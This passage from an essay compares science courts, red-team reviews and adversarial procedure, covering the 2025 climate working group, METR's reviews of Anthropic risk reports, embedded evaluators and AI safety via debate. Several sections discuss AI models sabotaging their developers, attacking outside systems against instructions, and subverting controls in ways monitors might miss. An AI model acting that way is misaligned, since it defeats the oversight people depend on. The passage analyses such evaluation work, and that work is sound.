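| Statistically significant at the 5% level | 16 | 5% | 57% |
| At least 95% probability of harm, from even odds | 20 | 0.3% | 88% |

The philosopher Carl Cranor (1993) argued in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* that this choice undermines the science court's claim to deal only in facts. He compared the 5% cutoff to the criminal standard of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". The comparison is loose, since 16 cases in the example imply only an 82% probability of harm, but he is right that the cutoff guards mainly against false alarms. Researchers have good reason for this, because a false result misdirects later work. They will probably find a missed effect eventually, but the delay harms people exposed to a carcinogen in the meantime.

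Most of the US laws Cranor had in mind leave a substance on the market until an agency shows that it is harmful. Judges who apply the standards of research science under those laws unintentionally favour sellers, because sales continue when harm is "not proven". A new food additive must instead be shown to be safe, so "not proven" is a reason to keep it off the market, as the aspartame board recommended. A science court that reports "no finding possible" will therefore often decide the matter in practice, even though it says nothing about policy.

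In one of Jasanoff's examples, EPA staff concluded from animal studies that Alar, a chemical used on apples, posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market. The agency's outside scientific panel judged all the studies flawed, so the EPA asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new ones, and Alar stayed in use. The new tests apparently confirmed the risk. Uniroyal withdrew the product under public pressure after an environmental group published its own alarming estimate of the risk.

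Jasanoff blames the confrontational procedure, in which outside scientists judged the agency. But the panel may have been right that the first studies were poor. The more serious problem was that its verdict on them also decided a separate question, whether growers could keep using Alar while better studies were done.

Cranor proposes to stop separating the two and debate each combination of data, standard and policy as a whole. That would bring back the confusion the science court was meant to remove, and officials would lose the list of agreed facts. It would be better for the sponsor to announce the burden and standard of proof before the hearing, and for the judges to report how strong the evidence is as well as whether it meets the standard. Cranor warns that only experts may understand results stripped of all policy judgment, but most officials should be able to understand a table like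 the one above if somebody explains it.

### Verdicts on AI danger

In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, makes a similar comparison between science and courts. Cotra points out that courts exclude rumours even though rumours are sometimes good evidence, and that scientists also restrict which evidence and arguments they admit. This lets people with different starting opinions agree on what survives, but it causes delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus.

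She thinks these norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because systems change faster than researchers can study them. A METR trial found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slower. When her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they did not want to risk working without AI.

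Cotra still defends the norms because she expects that if policymakers relied less on established science, vaccine bans would be a more likely result than thoughtful AI rules. She therefore has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, although she strongly disagrees with them about the danger of AI. Her worry is reasonable, but it applies to loosening the norms in general. A legislature can set a lower standard for one kind of decision, such as a temporary pause in releasing a model, without changing what scientists accept as established. Civil courts already use a lower standard of proof than criminal courts, and this isn't thought to undermine the criminal standard.

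The burden of proof matters in the proposed test of whether OpenAI's models would attack an outside system even when told not to. If the models attacked in six of the 100 runs, the result would fall between the two agreed thresholds and count as no finding. The company would then be allowed to release the models if critics had to prove danger, but not if it had to prove safety. Christiano and LeCun could accept every fact in the judges' report and still disagree about what should happen next.

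The judges could help by reporting how much the evidence should shift opinion. In the sweetener example, evidence that favours harm by three to one moves someone who began at 50% to 75%, and someone who began at 10% to 25%. Both can accept the ratio without agreeing on the starting point. But the ratio could be calculated only because the rival explanations predicted specific numbers of cases, 10 and 15. No such predictions exist for an AI takeover, so a ratio for that question would mostly reflect the judges' own opinions.

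Putting the burden of proof on companies is also difficult because no company could show with reasonable certainty that its models will never contribute to a takeover. A rule requiring this would amount to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. It would be more reasonable to require a company to prove a narrow claim, such as that its model attacks outside systems in fewer than one in 100 runs of an agreed test. Proving this at 95% confidence would take about 300 runs without an attack.

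## Red-team and blue-team reviews of an existing assessment

In a red-team and blue-team review, opponents identify the weak points of a written argument in writing. Judges also look for weak points, but convening them is slow and expensive. The assessment under review is usually one that somebody already relies on, such as a government's report on climate change or an AI company's report on the risks of its own models.

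### The rounds

A full review has five rounds.

1. The assessment. Its authors publish the text and list the claims on which the conclusion depends, so that readers can tell which objections matter.
2. The red team's critique. For each objection, the red team identifies the claim, explains what is wrong with it and names the evidence that would answer the objection. It also grades how serious the objection is, since raising a hundred objections takes much less work than answering them.
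3. The blue team's reply. The blue team accepts each objection and changes the text, narrows the claim, or rejects the objection and gives its reasons.
4. The rejoinder. The red team withdraws the objections that the reply has answered and restates the rest once. It may not add new ones, or the exchange would never end.
5. The moderator's summary. A moderator from neither team publishes a list of what changed, what remains in dispute and what evidence might resolve it. The moderator doesn't rule on who is right.

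The assessment sets the subject, so neither side can easily steer the argument towards its favourite questions. However, an assessment can mislead by omission, so the rules should let the red team object to what it leaves out. As in any procedure without judges, readers have to weigh the unresolved objections themselves.

A red-team review challenges an assessment of a system, whereas AI red teaming tests the system itself. The reviewer may accept every test result in the assessment and still object that the results don't support the conclusion.

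### Koonin's proposal of 2017

Steven Koonin set out the best-known plan for such a review in *A 'Red Team' Exercise Would Strengthen Climate Science*, which the Wall Street Journal published in April 2017. Koonin, a physicist who had been an energy official under President Obama, took the method from the national-security community. A red team of scientists would criticise a report written to guide policy, such as the US government's National Climate Assessment, and a blue team would rebut the criticism. They would exchange documents until little new emerged. A commission would moderate the exchange and hold hearings on where the teams agreed and disagreed. The whole process would be public.

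Many climate scientists and advocates dismissed the idea. WRI's *Pruitt's "Red Team-Blue Team" Exercise a Bad Fit for EPA Climate Science* said such exercises might encourage new ideas but should not be used to determine the science. A commentary in The Conversation noted that political attacks on climate science had already led to much defensive research, which had strengthened the field's foundations but caused delay. Majkut (2017), in *Can a Red Team Exercise Exorcise the Climate Debate?*, argued instead that scientists and advocates should see a properly run exercise as an opportunity.

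The critics had a good point about duplication. The UN's climate panel already invites written comments on its drafts, and its scientists answered about 78,000 of them for the 2021 report on the physical science. Koonin's plan would have added an organised opposition and a moderator independent of the authors. That might have been worth trying once, on a limited set of claims.

Scott Pruitt, who had often sued the EPA before he was appointed to run it, then adopted the idea. According to NYU Stern's summary of a Reuters report (2017), the agency was planning a debate that might be televised. Roberts (2017), in *Scott Pruitt's Terrible Plan to "Objectively" Assess Climate Science*, reports that Pruitt told a House subcommittee in December that the process would be under way by "early next year".

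The New York Times reported in March 2018 that John Kelly, President Trump's chief of staff, had stopped the climate red-team exercise before it started. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the format works, but it does show how easily a sponsor can slant it. Reason's *Red Teaming Climate Change* lists the topics in an earlier call for a climate red team, and they include "evidence for a low climate sensitivity", that is, that greenhouse gases warm the planet relatively little. A neutral organiser would have asked how high the sensitivity is. Another topic was the importance of affordable energy for human welfare, which no climate assessment could settle.

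### The Climate Working Group of 2025

Eight years later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five known critics of mainstream climate science: Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), he did this shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. Those scientists were the obvious candidates for a blue team to answer Wright's red team.

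The group's report appeared in July 2025 as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The five concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive policies to limit it might do more harm than good. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the EPA had received the report in May, about two months before other scientists could read it. The Wildlife Society describes how the EPA then used the report in proposing to remove greenhouse gases from vehicle emission standards. That proposal depended on rescinding the 2009 "endangerment finding", the EPA's determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

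In September more than 85 climate scientists organised and published their own reply of over 400 pages. They accused the five of citing the literature selectively and misrepresenting it. The National Academies of Sciences concluded separately that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

The five had set out their defence in the report's preface. They had agreed to write the report only if no official edited the text, and they said the department had kept to this. They had about two months for a draft, so they concentrated on topics they thought recent assessments had played down or ignored. This is a reasonable defence of a red team's critique, which doesn't need to be balanced if someone else will answer it. But Wright wrote in his foreword that he believed the report faithfully represented the state of climate science. He was presenting a one-sided case as an evaluation, much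 as Team B had in its 1976 report.

| Round | Koonin's plan of 2017 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | One published report | Several reports, from which the group chose topics |
| Critique | A red team of scientists | Five critics chosen by the energy secretary |
| Reply | An appointed blue team | Volunteers, after the EPA had proposed its rule |
| Rejoinder | Exchanges until little new emerges | None organised by the department |
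| Summary | Hearings run by a neutral commission | None |

By this measure, the department ran only the critique. Koonin, who had proposed the full procedure, was one of the five, and he could fairly answer that Wright decided how to run it. But that does not excuse using the critique in a proposed rule before anyone else had replied.

Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings and include a balance of viewpoints. The government argued that the law did not apply because the department had assembled the group merely to "exchange facts or information". Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected this argument in September. By then the department had dissolved the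 group and, as *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal* recounts, argued that the case was moot. Dissolving the group also left no official body to answer the scientists' criticisms.

In January 2026 Young ruled that the law had applied. Friedman, a reporter who covered the ruling, wrote that the department had not denied that it failed to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints. The ruling covered how the department had formed the group, but not whether the five were right. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* shows that Young dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence that it had broken the law. When the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it relied on a legal interpretation of the Clean Air Act rather than on the group's report.

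Judging by this case, a US agency that takes private advice from a red team alone will probably break the 1972 law, because a red team is unbalanced by design. Appointing both teams together and publishing their papers would meet much of what the law requires.

### Offices that dissent for a living

Some intelligence services keep a permanent office to argue against whatever their analysts believe. The best-known is in Israel, where military intelligence assumed in 1973 that Egypt would not go to war until it had acquired certain weapons, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Both countries attacked that October. Afterwards a commission of inquiry urged the government to draw on more than one source of assessment, and military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit.

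Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division of Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the unit employed experienced officers whom the analysts respected. These officers criticised the division's papers and wrote opposing ones, which went directly to the director of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment thought likely.

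According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned in the weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas might be about to escalate, when the prevailing view was that Hamas was deterred. If the reports are right, the unit did what its founders intended, but commanders did not act on its warning. The reports should be treated with some caution, because after a disaster everyone involved has a reason to recall having warned of it. It would also help to know how many of the unit's earlier warnings were mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that an office contests 50 assessments and two of them turn out to be wrong. The office will have been mistaken 48 times, so a busy commander who ignores its papers will usually be right to do so.

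An office like this works better if it contests only the assessments it finds weakest and a named official has to answer each of its papers. The Israeli unit's access to senior people was a considerable advantage, but access does not oblige anyone to respond.

### Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Some AI companies now publish risk reports arguing that their own models are safe enough to use. An outside critic is especially valuable because the company has written the assessment, holds most of the evidence and profits if readers believe it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's wishes. Anthropic released the report with two critiques, one by its own staff and one by METR, whose reviewers saw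 both the redacted and unredacted drafts (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, covering both the first published version and the revised version.

In another report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because it could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received the survey questions, a summary of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results of internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

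After seeing the survey questions, METR found several faults. Staff had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 40% chance and someone who saw none would have given the same answer. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. Following up only with people who gave alarming answers can make the results less alarming but not more so, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

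METR also thought 16 responses were too few to be strong evidence. Even with perfect wording, if one in six of the relevant staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Its broadest objection, which did not depend on private evidence, was that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

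METR graded each objection by whether it would change the main conclusion, and it rated none as critical. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons outside Anthropic's argument. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating dangerous research. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone.

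The exchange had most of the rounds of a red-team and blue-team review. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published on 8 May. It released two versions of its review, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The second version dropped two objections because Anthropic was going to correct the summary of the survey and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. The main objections remained, and the updated review contains no reply to them from Anthropic, so readers can't tell whether the company disagreed with them or accepted them too late to run a better survey.

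Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, but it did not veto or redact anything. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had not been published. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redaction in future.

### The August report and its two versions

By the next report, the dispute had moved to the objection about partial automation. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the early warning threshold Anthropic set for itself as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less confident. Its central estimate was just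 under two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Without access to the private version of the risk report, outsiders could not have known how close the company's own estimate was. A reviewer who reads both versions can check whether the public one is a fair summary, which critics of published reports usually cannot do.

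METR published the review alongside a larger study of the company's research, which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. The public record is worse for this study because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

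Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

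The second reason for the redactions is serious, since the details might well speed up the race that METR is worried about. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a single reviewer's judgement, however careful, is a weak substitute for the evidence. Anthropic could give the same material to a second team that expects little acceleration and publish both teams' conclusions without revealing more details.

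### What the September pledges have produced

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

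Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the arrangements show how much the terms vary. The details for Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

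| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No veto on findings; METR may publicly question redactions | OpenAI may limit the evidence published; Apollo may explain how this affects its work |

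Apollo's task looks the most like a review of an assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan, which has Apollo assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. If Apollo finds no attempts, the claim will be only as good as the records Apollo could search, so the limits on its access have to appear next to its findings.

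Apollo has less freedom to report its conversations with staff. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is better than silence, and it resembles a judge's finding that a question remains open because the company withheld the evidence.

Critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can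 ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a colleague who heard both accounts might well decide to say nothing to an assessor.

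Much of what the pledges had produced by late November was access and rules about access. METR's November study of Anthropic's research, the most substantial outside review so far, was done under an arrangement made before the pledges, as McCandlish pointed out.

### Signs that a review is a show

The easiest sign to spot is an interested party appointing the only team of critics, as Wright did. This sign isn't conclusive, because Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, and METR still criticised Anthropic. It matters more when the critic depends on the sponsor or shares its aims. METR relies on donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. By contrast, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, for its work, and the two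 companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Someone other than the company's managers could appoint the reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

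A missing right of reply is harder to notice, because a sponsor can invite comments that nobody has to answer. The energy department invited public comments on the Climate Working Group's report, then dissolved the group. Before the critique appears, an organiser should name who will answer it and by what date, and keep them in post until then. The right of reply also protects the critics, because when a company responds only by rewriting its report, readers may assume that the critics' remaining objections were mistaken.

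A review's conclusion can be announced beforehand through a one-sided mandate, such as a request for evidence that climate sensitivity is low, or through a decision that has already been made. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about three months when METR published its review of the February report, and the review of the August report came nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. Both reviews could influence the next report and lead the company to change its methods, but they could not affect the release of the models. A board that wants a review to affect a release has to commission it before the release date is fixed.

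Before the red team starts, a sponsor can show good faith by writing down which objection would change the decision if the blue team could not answer it. If the sponsor can't think of one, the review is not worth paying for.

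## Do opposing advocates help a judge find the truth? Theory and experiments

A red team is useful only if it finds faults that a claim's proponents missed, and if readers of the exchange can tell real faults from clever objections. Critics of the science court doubted both. In 1978 the legal scholar Abraham Sofaer called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth. In Jurs's summary, Sofaer argued that the procedure puts due process, fairness and neutrality ahead of reaching the correct result. Other critics thought Kantrowitz's supporters had confused fairness with accuracy. They feared that the court's findings would have a "false validity" that discouraged further research.

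If Sofaer was right, a sponsor who wants the truth should appoint an investigator and reserve advocates for disputes where the losers mainly need to be heard.

### Truth, justice and who controls the evidence

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker turned much the same idea into a theory, also in 1978. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, explains that they sorted disputes by what the parties stand to gain. In a cognitive conflict, everybody benefits from the correct answer. Their model for this was a scientist who investigates nature with no stake in the result. In a conflict of interest, one side gains what the other loses, as in a lawsuit over land. The parties will never agree that one outcome is correct, so they judge a decision by whether it divides things fairly.

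Thibaut and Walker also sorted procedures by who controls the evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, the decision-maker gathers it according to a single plan, which makes relevant facts more likely to turn up and easier to keep track of. In an adversarial procedure, the parties gather and present the evidence. The judge gets a fuller picture of each side's position, but also its bias, and the parties are more likely to think the outcome fair. Thibaut and Walker concluded that scientific disputes belong with expert investigators and lawsuits with advocates. For the few disputes that involve both kinds of conflict, they proposed two stages, the first to establish the facts and the second to divide the gains and losses.

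Nearly all the disputes proposed for science courts combine a question of fact with a conflict of interest. Whether a model attacks outside systems is a question of fact, but a yes would lose the company money and a no would damage its critics' reputation. Thibaut and Walker's two stages resemble Kantrowitz's separation of facts from policy, except that an expert investigator would replace the advocates in the factual stage. This would be an improvement if the investigator searched as hard as two rivals would and kept an open mind.

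Sevier tested public views of legal disputes and procedures in three experiments. Participants thought that a "whodunit" murder case was mainly about truth and that cases about how a reasonable person would have behaved were mainly about justice. They associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversarial ones with fairness, and they were more willing to accept a tribunal's decision when the procedure matched the dispute. This is a problem for supporters of the science court, because if the public regards a question as purely factual, using advocates may not even make the decision more acceptable, which is supposed to be their main advantage. But people also seem to prefer the system they are used to. Sevier cites a comparison in which Americans thought the adversarial system fairer and Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial one fairer.

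### The economic case for partisans

Economists have made a better case for advocates than lawyers usually do, because they don't assume that anyone wants to help the judge. Suppose an AI company runs ten tests of whether its model attacks outside systems, and the model attacks in four. The company shows the judge only the six clean results. A judge who knows that the company ran ten tests and wants to look safe can infer that the other four went badly. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a judge this shrewd and well informed may not need an opposing advocate.

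Most judges don't know how many tests the company ran. If it ran ten and reports only the six clean results, such a judge has no way to tell that the other four recorded attacks. A critic who holds the same ten records and wants the opposite verdict will show those four, so the judge will see everything without having to know anything in advance.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties does not generally protect an uninformed judge, but that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Even rival AI companies may not be opposed enough in a hearing, since neither gains by mentioning a weakness that their models share. The organisers should therefore check that each advocate benefits from exposing what the other would like to hide, not just that the two disagree.

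All this concerns evidence that somebody already holds. In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would look for evidence in the first place. They assumed that nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so rewards have to depend on the decision. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a regulator can tighten or loosen a rule. One search might find evidence of harm, and another might find evidence of safety. Each search costs 10 and succeeds half the time. The rule changes if only one search succeeds and stays the same if both or neither do.

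| Who searches | Chance of a reward | Cost to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral investigator, one search | 50% | 10 |
| Neutral investigator, both searches | 50% | 20 |
| Each of two advocates, one search | 25% | 10 |

The neutral investigator gets a reward when the rule changes, since a reward for leaving it alone would pay people to do nothing. A second search doubles the investigator's cost without improving the chance of a reward, because it is as likely to cancel the first search's finding as to find evidence when the first search found none, so no reward is large enough to make it worthwhile. An advocate gets a reward only if the rule moves in the direction they favor, which happens when their search succeeds and their opponent's fails. A reward of slightly more than 40 covers the cost, so both advocates search and the regulator sees both kinds of evidence.

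The weak point of this argument is its assumption that investigators can be rewarded only for the effect of their findings. A sponsor who can inspect the search, for instance by requiring a log of every study the investigator consulted, can pay one neutral person to search for evidence on both sides. The argument is strongest where investigators become famous only if their report changes something.

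Markus, in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy*, adds that a neutral investigator may not stay neutral. Once a tribunal prefers one answer, it starts to select and interpret evidence as an advocate would, without an opponent to stop it. Markus was an appeals judge who chaired an institute for trial advocacy, so he had a professional stake in the question. He also limited his claim that adversarial motives are stronger to cases "when the subject is interpersonal conflict". Disputes about missiles or sweeteners are not officially interpersonal conflicts.

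### What law students did with the facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested whether advocates search harder for facts. The experimenters gave 104 first-year law students a criminal case in which a man had stabbed his friend after the friend knocked him down in a tavern. The students bought facts about the case, each costing more than the last, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half acted for one of the two men and stood to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

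Advocates searched harder than the court's helpers only when most of the facts were against them. When three-quarters were unfavourable, advocates bought about 26 facts on average and the helpers bought about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ reliably.

The two groups differed far more in what they passed on. On a scale from 0 (the student gave the judge the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (the greatest possible slant), the court's helpers averaged 0.01 to 0.15 across conditions and the advocates 0.81 to 0.97. Advocates who expected to face another advocate slanted their evidence slightly less than those who expected a neutral opponent, but they still left out nearly everything that hurt their side.

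Extra effort by the losing side can mislead a judge. Suppose the facts favour one of two opposing advocates by three to one. Going by the experiment's averages, the advocate with the weak case buys 27.5 facts, of which about seven are helpful, and the advocate with the strong case buys 17, of which about 13 are helpful. If each passes on only the helpful ones, the weak side supplies about 35% of what the judge sees, although only 25% of the facts support it. The distortion is similar to giving equal time to a view that few specialists hold, but it arises without an equal-time rule.

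A judge who weighs facts instead of counting them will be less affected. Organisers can also require advocates to hand over everything they found, including what hurts their case, as the court's helpers did voluntarily. The experiment was small, with eight to ten students in each condition, and its subject, a tavern fight, has little in common with a scientific literature that both sides can look up. But where only one side can search the evidence, I see no reason why scientists with a stake in the result would behave better than law students with a few dollars at stake.

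Advocates did protect judges from another error. Sevier describes an experiment, published by the same researchers in 1972, in which judges first learned how similar cases had ended. Those who then heard the new case in an inquisitorial format leaned towards the earlier verdicts, while those who heard opposing advocates did not. An expert panel that has already found several AI models safe could easily lean towards finding the next one safe too.

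### Private, unverifiable and costly evidence

The economic argument for advocates holds when both sides can get the evidence, the judge can check it, and both sides have the resources to look for it. Disputes about AI often meet none of these conditions.

In the example of the ten tests, suppose that only the company has the records. The critic can say that there may be bad results, but a critic would say that whether or not there were any, so the judge learns nothing from it. An easy remedy is to require the company to register each test before running it, as medical researchers register clinical trials. A judge who sees ten registered tests and six results can then tell without anyone's help that four results are missing and were probably bad for the company.

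Evidence that the judge can't verify helps little. Suppose a former employee tells the critic that four tests went badly, and the company denies it. Both sides would say the same things if the story were a false rumour and all the tests had been clean, so the exchange should not change the judge's mind. It becomes useful if somebody with access to the records, such as an embedded evaluator, can tell the judge which side is right.

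Suppose that the critic in the regulator's example has no access to the model and must pay 60 for a search instead of 10. The expected reward is still only about 10, so the critic does not search. The company does, finds evidence of safety half the time, and gets the rule loosened whenever it does. Had the critic searched too, the company would have succeeded in only a quarter of cases. In the other quarter, where the critic's search would have prevented this, the judge hears a critic with no evidence and cannot tell whether none exists or nobody could afford to find it.

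The Task Force's plan would have helped here, because each case manager's bid included a budget for the sponsor to pay. For AI, the sponsor would also have to make the company run tests that the critic designs, since funding alone wouldn't give the critic access to an unreleased model. Equal access does not help if the evidence does not exist, as the rival teams found in 1976 when they argued about the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

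### Assigned and sincere opponents

Management researchers have tested structured disagreement within a single group. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students analyse a company's problems. In the devil's advocacy groups, some members drafted a recommendation and the rest criticised it. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also drafted a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions. The remaining groups discussed the case until they agreed.

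Recommendations from groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry were rated as better than those from consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out the assumptions behind a plan. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted the decision more readily. Charles Schwenk combined experiments of this kind in 1990 and found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply following an expert's recommendation, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

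These results favour some organised criticism over none, and criticism is also the easiest thing for an expert panel to add. They are only indirect evidence about whether it helps people find the truth, because a business case has no known correct answer and raters may reward a plan for sounding well argued. The results also conflict with the idea that a hearing makes people happier with the outcome, but these students had no stake in the company, and someone about to lose their livelihood may care more about the chance to object.

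It also matters whether critics believe what they argue. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which everyone knew a member was playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking. In a related experiment, listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had considered the other side.

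Kantrowitz wanted advocates who believed their case, and these experiments suggest he was right. They may also help explain why commanders could ignore Israel's devil's advocate unit, since everyone knew its officers' job was to disagree. An organiser who can find a sincere critic should prefer one to a talented actor. However, Nemeth's group measured how people thought, not whether they got the right answer, so a sincere critic with a bad argument might have had the same effect.

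### Two AI systems and a human judge

The largest recent body of evidence on advocates comes from AI researchers, who needed a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

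If an argument in this game has a thousand steps and one is wrong, the opponent can point to that step, and the judge has to check only that one. Irving and colleagues described this advantage using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how hard they are. A judge who checks a single system's answer can handle the class of questions called NP, whose answers have short proofs. One example is whether a sudoku can be solved, where a completed grid is the proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could reach the right answer on any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes working out who would win many board games if neither player made a mistake.

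They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a third, the judge, which had to name the digit after seeing only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them, so the game had the opposed interests and checkable evidence on which Milgrom and Roberts's argument depends.

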